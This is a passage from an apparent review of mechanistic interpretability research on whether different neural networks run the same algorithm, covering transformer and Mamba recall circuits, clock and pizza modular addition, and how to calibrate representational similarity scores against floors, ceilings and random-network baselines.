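Large edits can have the opposite effect. Suppose P and Q each have two active neurons and 98 idle ones, and the edits scramble the idle neurons. Most of the distance between any two variants then comes from the idle neurons. The result of each comparison is nearly random, so congruity is close to 1 even though the algorithms differ.

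Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the edits determine which level of interpretation the method compares. They argue that if replacing all of a network's internal functions counts as an intervention, then some intervention can turn the network into any other implementation with the same architecture. But they edited only unused attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia, and those edits can't change how a network encodes a variable.

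Their own sampling theorem shows why this matters. To estimate κ to within ε with probability 1 − q, it is enough to sample

m ≥ (ln C − ln q) / p_min

edits. Here C is the number of regions of radius ε/2 needed to cover all the implementations, and p_min is the smallest probability that an edit lands in any one of them. With 100 regions, q = 0.05 and p_min = 0.01, this comes to about 760 edits. If the edits can never reach one of the regions, p_min is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of samples.

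The permutation experiment largely avoids this problem because its variants came from separate training runs with different architectures, but that option requires knowing the algorithm. In the language models, the high scores within families show that the edits were large enough to blur the differences between model sizes, but not that the same edits would work across seeds. The models that He and colleagues compared would be a good test because they share GPT-2 small's architecture and differ only in seed.

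### Does the method need a circuit first?

Choosing which components to edit requires knowing which ones are safe to change, and that seems to require finding the circuit first. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general. Sun and Toneva reply that they only need a list of components that are individually unimportant, and that existing methods can produce one with little computation.

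However, components that are individually unimportant can be important together. Suppose two neurons both hold a positive sum s, and the next layer uses the larger value. Setting either neuron to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero gives the next layer zero instead of s. Researchers therefore need to check that each edited variant still performs the task.

The list may also depend on the test sentences. Makou and colleagues cite work showing that different sentence templates lead to systematically different circuits for the names task, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. A head that appears inactive on one template may therefore be part of the circuit on another.

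### Linear distance and other approaches

Congruity is also limited by its reliance on linear similarity. Suppose one network for P encodes s as a single number and another uses a separate neuron for each value. No linear map can turn the first encoding into the second, and d_repr uses whichever direction fits worse, so the networks count as different. Sun and Toneva point out that researchers could transform the activations before comparing them, or use another measure. But a flexible enough transformation can make unrelated networks match, as unrestricted alignment maps can.

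Other methods also avoid naming the algorithm. The tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues doesn't need a candidate algorithm or edited variants, but it compares functions, so an ideal version would give P and Q a perfect score. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns a functional alignment between the circuits of two language models without fitting a high-level algorithm to either. It doesn't require the circuits to have the same structure, on the grounds that two circuits can function alike without overlapping.

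## Can networks with different parts run the same algorithm?

Two networks can run the same algorithm using different attention heads, or even different kinds of component. To show that they do, researchers have to recognise the same steps when different parts carry them out. Researchers studying the same networks have sometimes disagreed about whether the steps were the same.

### Heads that change roles during training

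The parts of a network that do a task can change during training. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training text. In Pythia-160M, performance hardly changed even as individual attention heads changed what they did. One head began copying the correct name in the names task after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head predicted the next item in sequences such as the days of the week, but lost this behaviour near the end of training, while a head six layers later showed more of it.

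To test whether the algorithm had changed, they started from the three-step circuit in the fully trained model. At each earlier checkpoint, they identified the heads then performing each step and disabled them. They then divided the resulting damage by the damage from disabling everything that could have affected the same later stage. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. It didn't shift when individual heads changed roles.

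This is good evidence that the model kept relying on the same three steps. Tigges and colleagues chose the heads afresh at each checkpoint, so turnover among the heads doesn't affect their measure, which is appropriate when testing for a shared algorithm. But the measure can't detect a change inside a step, and with a share of 50%, other processes could also be involved. They also applied it only to the names task, and they think it's very possible that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, would show a different pattern.

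### Transformers and state-space models

In Pythia, one attention head took over from another, but recognising the same steps is harder when the networks are built from different kinds of component. A transformer's attention heads can draw on information from every earlier token. A state-space model processes the text in order and compresses it into a fixed-size memory. Mamba, a family of state-space models, also has a short convolution in each layer, which mixes each token's activations with those of the three tokens before it.

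*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same text. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on both models and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activation correlated most strongly with its own. Two further comparisons show how much of the mismatch between features comes from the difference in architecture.

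| What Pythia's features were compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A Mamba model | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| A second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture reduced the match only slightly more than changing the seed. However, the best matches were mostly features that respond to a single token, which any language model probably needs. Mamba also has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidate matches, which may have raised the match scores a little. Similar features also don't show that two networks compute those features in the same way.

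Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested the computation directly. They trained small models to recall a value from a list of pairs. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3, because 3 followed C earlier. Transformers usually do this by induction, in which an early layer copies information about the key, C, to the position of its value, 3. At the final C, a later layer then finds the position that carries information about C and copies the value from there.

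Arora and colleagues changed the key in the list, which made the question unanswerable. They then restored the original activations at a single position between the first and second layers. If restoring them at the value's position recovers the correct answer, information about the key has already moved there, as induction requires. If restoring them at the final position recovers it, the first layer has already retrieved the value. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for the widest models.

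| Model | Original list | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

By this test, the mechanisms differ, but Arora and colleagues concluded otherwise after they intervened inside Mamba's layers. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the position of the *next* key. In the example, information about C would reach the position of F. The state-space memory then retrieved the value. They count this as induction because the model still links the key to its value before retrieving the value. Wang and colleagues had already seen a similar shift in a Mamba model trained on ordinary text, and called it "off-by-one".

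The two verdicts are about the same networks. Mamba's recall looks like one step when viewed between layers and two steps when viewed inside the layer. Whether it counts as induction also depends on whether the definition requires information from the key to reach the value's position.

The architecture doesn't completely determine which version a model learns. Mamba failed at this task without convolutions. On a second task, in which keys and values could be any distance apart, Mamba learned without convolutions, and it stored the key's information at the value, as transformers do.

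Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found a shared mechanism in much larger, pretrained models. In a multiple-choice question, a "gather" head condenses each answer option into its last token, and an "aggregate" head combines these summaries to find the right letter. Bick and colleagues removed one head at a time from a shortened version of Llama 3.1 8B.

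| Heads removed | Multiple-choice test (MMLU) | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| The gather head | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| The aggregate head | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Two state-space models also depended on a few crucial layers for the multiple-choice test, where guessing would give 25%. One of them was trained to imitate Llama, so its result is weak evidence that the mechanism arises independently.

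Bick and colleagues contrast their finding with the single-step retrieval that Arora and colleagues had reported, and attribute the difference to shallow models and artificial tasks. The result from inside Mamba's layers resolves part of the conflict. The two kinds of evidence also support claims at different levels of detail. Removing heads shows that both architectures depend on a few components with similar roles, while restoring activations shows where a particular piece of information is. Bick and colleagues also found that state-space models gather and aggregate less sharply than transformers, and need more heads to do it equally well.

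Other results suggest larger differences. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than a transformer before induction emerges, because it builds up the repeated pattern gradually. In the counting experiments described earlier, recurrent networks kept a running count and transformers did not. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) still treats as an open question whether a fixed-size memory changes the concepts a model learns.

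### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-studied dispute concerns a simpler task, modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). Networks trained on this task often place the numbers on a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. A network can get from these points to the answer in at least two ways.

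The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. A network stores points as coordinates, so it has to add angles using the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y.

For 8 and 6, these give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. The network must therefore multiply values that come from a by values that come from b. Attention can do this because it multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input.

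The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points. The points for 8 and 6 are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0), so their average is (−0.75, −0.43). This lies inside the circle, at an angle of 210° and a distance of 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2.

The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the centre. The average for 1 + 1 is at 30° and the average for 8 + 6 is at 210°, but both angles double to 60°.

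| Sum | Result of the clock's addition | Pizza's average | Pizza's angle after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 60°, length 1 | 210°, length 0.87 | 60° |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 60°, length 1 | 30°, length 1 | 60° |
| 8 + 2 = 10 | 300°, length 1 | length 0 | none |

The last row shows the pizza algorithm's weakness. The numbers 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 3 and 9 also average to the centre, although all three pairs have different sums. In general, the length of the average is |cos(15° × (a − b))|, so it depends on the difference between the inputs.

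A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. If the average is (x, y), the network can compute |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 8 + 6, these are 0.32 and 0.61, which give an angle of about 63°, and the nearest number is still 2.

### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, introduced the pizza algorithm and argued that small changes to a network can determine whether it learns this algorithm or the clock algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Some had constant attention weights, so attention could only add the vectors for a and b, while others learned their attention weights as usual.

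A network gives each possible answer c a score and picks the highest. Let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers. The two algorithms predict these scores:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both formulas give the correct answer the highest score, except that the pizza scores are all zero if a and b are exactly opposite each other. Networks compensate by using several circles that order the numbers differently, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, whereas with three circles it was 91.4%. On individual circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

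They proposed two metrics to classify networks automatically:

- Gradient symmetricity asks whether a small change to a's vector affects a score in the same way as the same change to b's vector. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the vectors, so its gradients are identical.
- Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b. It is the average spread of this score among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs.

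| Metric | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with different mixtures of constant and learned attention. As the share of learned attention increased, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks may combine the two, with certain circles working like clocks and others like pizzas. The main comparison left out many networks, because only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles.

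Both metrics describe how the scores respond to the inputs, without measuring the hidden neurons. Two networks could therefore also differ on these metrics because their later steps combine several circles differently.

### Did the two types of network ever differ?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined the hidden neurons and concluded that both types of network learn the pizza's disc. They start from a "simple neuron", whose value before ReLU is

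h = cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′),

where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two inputs on one circle, and φ and φ′ are fixed shifts that the neuron has learned. If the shifts are equal, the formula becomes

h = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ.

Every neuron for that circle is then a weighted sum of the same two quantities, so the table of their activations has rank 2. These quantities are twice the coordinates of the pizza's average, and across all inputs they fill a disc.

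If the two shifts are independent, the neurons depend on four quantities, the cosines and sines of θ_a and θ_b. The table then has rank 4, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which records a and b separately. Under the theorem's assumptions about the shifts, one of these two cases almost certainly holds. The first layer cannot hold the clock's result in either case, because cos(θ_a + θ_b) contains products of a's coordinates with b's.

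Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested whether real networks have such neurons by comparing Zhong's two types of transformer with two simpler networks. One, the adder, adds the vectors for a and b before its hidden layer, while the other places them side by side. In the adder and both transformers, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons for one circle, as expected for a disc. This was true even of a clock network downloaded from Zhong's code repository. The side-by-side network needed four dimensions.

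They then studied 703 trained networks (or 703 of each architecture, according to an appendix). For each neuron, they recorded the inputs a and b that activate it most. When the shifts are equal, a = b at this point. They compared the resulting distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only for identical distributions.

| Architectures compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Constant attention and learned attention | 0.034 |
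| Adder and constant attention | 0.097 |
| Adder and learned attention | 0.124 |
| Side-by-side and learned attention | 0.172 |
| Side-by-side and constant attention | 0.199 |
| Adder and side-by-side | 0.289 |

A figure caption in the same paper gives 0.024 for the first pair. By either number, the two transformers are much closer to each other than to the adder. All the differences were statistically significant, including the one between the two transformers. But with 20,000 sampled points per architecture, even a small difference can be significant, so the size of the difference is more informative.

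These results make it unlikely that learned-attention networks are pure clocks, but they don't show that the two types of transformer are the same. The location of a neuron's strongest response reveals its shifts only if it is a simple neuron. According to an appendix, some neurons in the learned-attention networks also contain a term that depends on a + b, as the clock requires, and attention is a weak nonlinearity.

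Zhong's two metrics, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, still separate learned-attention from constant-attention transformers to some extent. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed them, the distance between the two types was 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference in their table, and 0.21 on distance irrelevance. They nevertheless describe the transformers as very close under all metrics. Individual learned-attention networks varied widely on both metrics, and some were indistinguishable from constant-attention ones.

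Finally, a shared disc in one layer doesn't determine what later layers do with it. To test how much a network relies on each algorithm, one could take two sums with the same answer and replace each sum's vector on a given circle with the average of the two. For example, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both equal 2 modulo 12. In a clock, the two sums have the same vector, so the replacement would change nothing. In a pizza, their vectors point in opposite directions and have lengths 0.87 and 1. The average has a length of only 0.07, so the circle's contribution to the correct answer would almost disappear. A network that mixes the algorithms would lose part of that contribution.

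### A coarser algorithm for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) had earlier replied differently to Zhong and colleagues in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They accept that clock and pizza circuits can be very different, but argue that both carry out the same abstract algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph, which is the same algorithm whether a program stores its data in a linked list or a queue.

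Their algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a modulus is the product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders for those numbers identify the answer. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 8 + 6 in two parts:

- 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11.
- 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10.

Only 2 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers spaced equally around the circle.

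A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are groups of neighbours on a reordered circle. For example, counting round a 12-hour clock in steps of 5 gives the order 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. The neighbours of 2 are now 9 and 7, while on an ordinary clock they are 1 and 3. If one group of neurons narrows the answer to 1, 2 or 3 and another narrows it to 9, 2 or 7, only 2 remains. A real network narrows the answer in a similar way, but by adding up graded scores rather than comparing lists.

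They also calculate how many circles a network needs. If it chooses m circles at random and adds their scores, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five circles are enough. Earlier studies had found between three and eight.

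In the experiments, the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, consistent with this formula. Researchers could replace the neurons with fitted sine waves without reducing accuracy. This worked across many training settings and in networks with up to four layers, though the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, networks more often learned the circles that correspond to exact cosets.

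However, the algorithm is very broad. Any neuron that applies ReLU to a sine wave is active on an approximate coset, by the definition of the term. The proposal therefore amounts to little more than the claim that networks combine a few sine waves of different frequencies. This claim rules out some alternatives, such as a memorised table, and correctly predicts how the number of circles grows. But it leaves out how the network combines a with b on each circle, which is where the clock and the pizza differ.

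### Two different replies

Both papers present their results as support for universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar mechanisms, but their claims differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim that Zhong's two types of transformer use the same algorithm, which would mean that Zhong and colleagues misclassified the learned-attention networks. Evidence that such a network mostly multiplies a's coordinates by b's would refute this claim. McCracken and colleagues claim that the networks share an algorithm at a coarser level, which could be true even if Zhong and colleagues classified every network correctly.

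Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also make the coarser kind of claim about the side-by-side network. They agree that it forms a torus and not a disc. But adding the torus's coordinates for a to its coordinates for b produces the disc, so they treat the disc as a simplified version of the torus and place both in one class. One could equally emphasise the difference, because the torus keeps 8 + 2 and 3 + 9 apart, while the disc puts both at its centre, and no later layer could separate them using that circle alone.

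### Composing rearrangements

A similar dispute concerns networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of a list into one. McCracken and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda that these networks generalise the clock by representing each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues consider this a refutation of the matrix account. They conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will explain what networks learn for every task of this kind, though the evidence so far covers only modular addition and rearrangements.

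The coset and matrix accounts can be hard to tell apart. For example, three items have six rearrangements, and grouping these by which item ends up last gives three cosets of two rearrangements each. A network could determine the whole order by working out which item ends up last and which ends up first. But the simplest matrix for a rearrangement has one row for each position, with a 1 marking the item that ends up there, so the last row identifies the same coset. In this case, both accounts use some of the same facts, but they differ on whether the network multiplies whole matrices to obtain them.

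### Is there a fact about when two algorithms are the same?

Computer scientists faced this problem long before anyone analysed circuits in neural networks. A natural way to define an algorithm is as a class of equivalent programs, but this requires a criterion for when two programs are equivalent. *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

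People disagree about whether two procedures are the same algorithm even when every step of both is known. Euclid's algorithm, for example, finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. The usual modern version uses division. For 10 and 4, it replaces 10 with 2, the remainder after dividing by 4, and stops because 2 divides 4. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, so 10 and 4 become 6 and 4, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 2. This takes more steps but needs no division. Most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm, but it is also reasonable to call them different algorithms.

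Translating both versions into a simple programming language doesn't settle the question either, because the choice of language decides the answer. If the language has no division, the most natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, and the two programs become the same.

The answer also depends on what someone wants to do with the algorithm. Suppose one program produces a long text and a second program reads it. We could store the whole text, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it, which is slow but takes very little. The difference between these methods is a detail when time and memory are plentiful, but it makes them different algorithms when either is scarce.

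Even for one person with one purpose, sameness may not be transitive. Blass describes sorting exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack has one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds all the papers. Changing the stack size slightly hardly seems to create a new algorithm, yet a chain of such changes connects two algorithms that most people consider different. Quicksort, which divides a list around a chosen "pivot" element, gives a similar chain. The pivot may be the median of three elements, or five, or seven, and so on until finding it is almost as hard as sorting the whole list.

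### Does the argument apply to networks?

This argument may not apply to trained networks. Blass and colleagues point out that an equivalence relation that works for a large class of programs also works for any smaller class within it. A relation that works for the smaller class may not work for the larger one, so "the same algorithm" could have a precise meaning for trained networks, a much more restricted class, even if it has none for programs in general. We therefore need examples from networks.

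The two verdicts on Mamba resemble the two versions of Euclid's algorithm, because a whole layer can count as one step, just as a division can.

Whether two mechanisms count as the same also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose someone wants to stop a model from recalling a particular value by editing the activations at that value's position, between the two layers. This should work in the transformer but not in most of the Mamba models, so their mechanisms differ for this purpose. The mechanisms are the same for someone who only wants to know whether the model links keys to values before retrieving them.

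Six hypothetical networks that do modular addition with five circles each could form a chain of small changes. The first uses the pizza algorithm on all five circles, the next uses the clock algorithm on one and the pizza algorithm on four, and so on until the last uses the clock algorithm on all five. Neighbouring networks differ in only one circle, which we might dismiss as a detail, but the first and last networks run what Zhong and colleagues call different algorithms.

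Requiring an exact match, circle by circle, would make the relation transitive, but it would also separate two pizza networks that differ only in that one uses four circles and the other five. A rule that ignores the number of circles and the way the network combines a and b would also be transitive, and it would put all six networks in the same class, much as McCracken and colleagues do.

Many precise equivalence relations for networks exist. The argument of Blass and colleagues counts only against the idea that one of them is correct for every purpose. They expect any worthwhile notion of sameness to suit a more or less specific purpose. Sun and Toneva's definition fits this expectation, since it applies only after someone has chosen the level of detail at which to compare algorithms.

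Settling the definition would not end every dispute about networks, because researchers also disagree about what each network does. Everyone can read both versions of Euclid's algorithm and agree on what each one does, but a trained network comes with no such text. Whether the disc and the torus belong to the same class is a matter of definition, but finding out how much a learned-attention transformer multiplies a's coordinates by b's requires further experiments on the network.

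## How high must a similarity score be?

A similarity score, such as a CKA of 0.6, means little by itself. If unrelated networks of the same size score 0.55 and two copies of one network score 0.95, then 0.6 is barely better than chance. If unrelated networks score 0.05 and the copies only reach 0.65, then 0.6 is nearly as high as it could be. A score is easier to interpret as a position between a floor and a ceiling:

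(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

This is 0.125 in the first case and about 0.92 in the second.

### Floors and ceilings

A floor is the score of a pair of networks that lacks the relation we are looking for, and a ceiling is the score of a pair as similar as we could reasonably expect.

| Comparison | Type | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| The same two networks, with the inputs shuffled in one | Floor | The numbers of neurons and inputs, and the search for a match |
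| Untrained networks | Floor | Similarity that the inputs and architecture produce without learning |
| Networks trained on another task | Floor | Similarity that almost any training would produce |
| A network and itself | Ceiling | Randomness in the method of comparison |
| A network and a copy retrained on fresh data | Ceiling | Noise in the training data |
| Other seeds of the same recipe | Ceiling | Differences that come from the random start |

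Shuffling the inputs, so that each input's activations in one network are paired with a different input's activations in the other, gives a baseline similarity score. Two language models could easily exceed this baseline, for example if both merely responded more strongly to longer words. Untrained networks give a stricter baseline because their inputs are correctly paired. A network trained on another task gives an even stricter one. If two networks that add numbers are no more alike than a network that adds numbers and one that compares them, their similarity is not evidence that they add in the same way.

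Comparing a network with itself gives an informative ceiling only if the method involves some randomness, because otherwise the score is always 1, as it is with CKA. Training autoencoders does involve randomness, and two sets trained on the same Pythia model scored 0.81 against each other. That was the ceiling for Mamba's score of 0.74.

A retrained copy can set a surprisingly low ceiling. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied identical linear networks trained on separate samples of noisy data. If there are more training examples than input dimensions, the correlation between the directions that two networks learn is

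ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)),

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise and α is the number of examples per input dimension. If signal and noise are equally strong, ρ is 0.91 for α = 11, 0.5 for α = 2, and only 0.09 for α = 1.1. With fewer examples than dimensions, a different formula applies, and ρ recovers slightly, to 0.17 for α = 0.5. Umar and Laio found a similar dip in nonlinear networks trained on real data, at about the point where a network can just fit all its training examples.

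The similarity between networks trained from different seeds is a natural ceiling for the score, but it is easy to misinterpret. McCoy's 100 BERTs were trained the same way, yet only some of them used syntax, so an average over all pairs would mix pairs that work alike with pairs that don't. This similarity also can't be the ceiling when the question is whether different seeds produce the same mechanism, because it is then the score we are trying to judge.

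### The best of many chance matches

Researchers often search for a feature's best match in another network, and the best of many chance matches can look impressive. Suppose we compare one feature with 10,000 unrelated features on N inputs, and all the activations are independent and roughly normal. Each correlation is typically about 1/√N in size. But the largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best correlation is therefore about

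tanh(3.85/√(N − 3)),

where tanh accounts for the fact that a correlation can't exceed 1.

| Inputs | Best of 10,000 chance correlations |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 |

Two sets of 10,000 features form 100 million possible pairs. If we search all of them for the best match using 200 inputs, the highest correlation we would expect by chance rises to about 0.39.

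Searching for the best match inflates its correlation, which we can correct for by measuring the correlation on held-out inputs. With 400 inputs, we can choose the best match on 200 and measure its correlation on the other 200. For unrelated features, the correlation averages 0.27 on the inputs used to choose the match. On the held-out inputs, it averages zero and falls between −0.14 and 0.14 about 95% of the time. A real correlation of 0.6 stays at about 0.6. The held-out inputs have to be independent, however. Ten thousand words from 50 documents provide much less evidence than 10,000 unrelated words, and words from one document shouldn't appear in both halves.

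The same problem arises when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best pair. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that if the networks are unrelated, the expected best score among M pairs is at most

μ + Cσ√(ln M),

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures its spread, and C is a constant. Two networks with 12 layers have 144 pairs, and two with 80 layers have 6,400, which raises the last term by about a third. Deeper networks can therefore look more alike just because there are more pairs to choose from.

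Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search on shuffled inputs, using the same shuffle for every layer, and recording the best score each time. Correcting each pair separately and then choosing the best still gave inflated scores.

### How the numbers of inputs and neurons bias the score

Too few inputs can make unrelated networks look similar. If each network has d neurons that hold independent noise of equal variance, linear CKA on N inputs is about d/(N + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.16 for 195 neurons and 0.89 for 8,192. Real activations vary mostly along fewer than d directions, so the score expected by chance is lower, but it still tends to rise with width.

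Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem. It measures the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common. For unrelated networks and N inputs, the expected overlap is k/(N − 1), regardless of the number of neurons. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

Recording only some of the neurons makes similar networks look different. This mainly affects brain recordings, but it can also affect comparisons that sample neurons from a large model. The denominator of centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares each network with itself, so it includes the large products of each neuron's responses with themselves. The numerator compares two different sets of neurons, so it has no such products. When few neurons are recorded, these products make the denominator too large and the score too low.

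Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculate the size of this bias. Even after the usual correction for the number of inputs, the measured CKA is roughly the true CKA divided by

√[(1 + (γ_A − 1)/Q_A)(1 + (γ_B − 1)/Q_B)],

where Q is the number of neurons recorded from each network and γ is the effective number of dimensions along which the full representation varies. With 300 dimensions and 200 neurons per network, two perfectly similar networks score about 0.40. Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that leaves out each neuron's product with itself. It removes most of the bias.

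*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) attributes the loss to weaker patterns of activity across the inputs, which blend into one another when few neurons are sampled. Suppose one pattern is stronger than the rest, which are all equally strong. A standard result is that this pattern can be detected in the sample only if its variance is more than 1 + √(N/Q) times theirs, where N is the number of inputs and Q is the number of neurons. With 400 inputs and 100 neurons, the threshold is 3 times. Kang and colleagues can estimate the true similarity from a small sample, but they have to assume how quickly the patterns weaken, and they can recover only the strongest ones.

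No estimator of CKA or the squared Procrustes distance can be completely unbiased, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance*. The squared distance they study, which compares the same tables of dot products as CKA without dividing by their size, does have an unbiased estimator. Its error depends on

ε = 1/N + 1/Q_A + 1/Q_B.

With 1,000 inputs and 50 neurons from each network, ε is 0.041. Doubling the number of inputs lowers it only to 0.0405, while doubling the number of neurons lowers it to 0.021. The complexity of the inputs doesn't affect how fast ε falls, so natural images don't necessarily require much more data than simple patterns. But the usual way to estimate the uncertainty, by resampling the data, is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, as it would be if the two networks had the same geometry.

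### Plausible findings in random networks

Researchers need untrained networks to tell how much of a finding comes from the inputs and how much from training, which shuffling can't show. Several popular methods give convincing results even on untrained networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner. Their analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of locations tested. The paper looks for similar mistakes in AI research. In one experiment, simple classifiers were trained to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. These classifiers did better than chance at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 copies of BERT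 with random weights.

It also matters which weights are randomised. In another experiment, the paper predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations. The vectors that represent individual words already explained about 45% of the variance. When these vectors were kept and the later layers were randomised, the last layer still explained about 38%. The trained later layers did better than the random ones, but randomising the whole network would have exaggerated how much they contributed.

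Sparse autoencoders also find features in random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, especially with larger Pythia models, its predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. But in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they mostly still responded to only one or a few.

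This is a problem for anyone who looks for the same features in several networks. A feature for the word "the" may turn up in every network, trained or not, because the word is in every input, so finding it in several networks doesn't show that training led them to a shared mechanism.

A related test randomises the autoencoder instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of their autoencoders at random values or kept them close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features and 0.73 for editing facts in a model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. In a simulation with known true features, some much rarer than others, three of four designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

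### Testing the measures on known cases

A well-calibrated score is still useless if the measure doesn't detect the differences that matter. Researchers can check whether it does by using networks whose relation they already know. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the largest such study, compares 24 measures on models of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether networks with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy or outputs. Three check whether pairs of networks trained in the same way score higher than pairs trained with different amounts of random labelling, misleading shortcuts or altered data. The last checks whether nearby layers score higher than distant ones.

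The table gives results for two of these tests. A value of 1 would be perfect in either.

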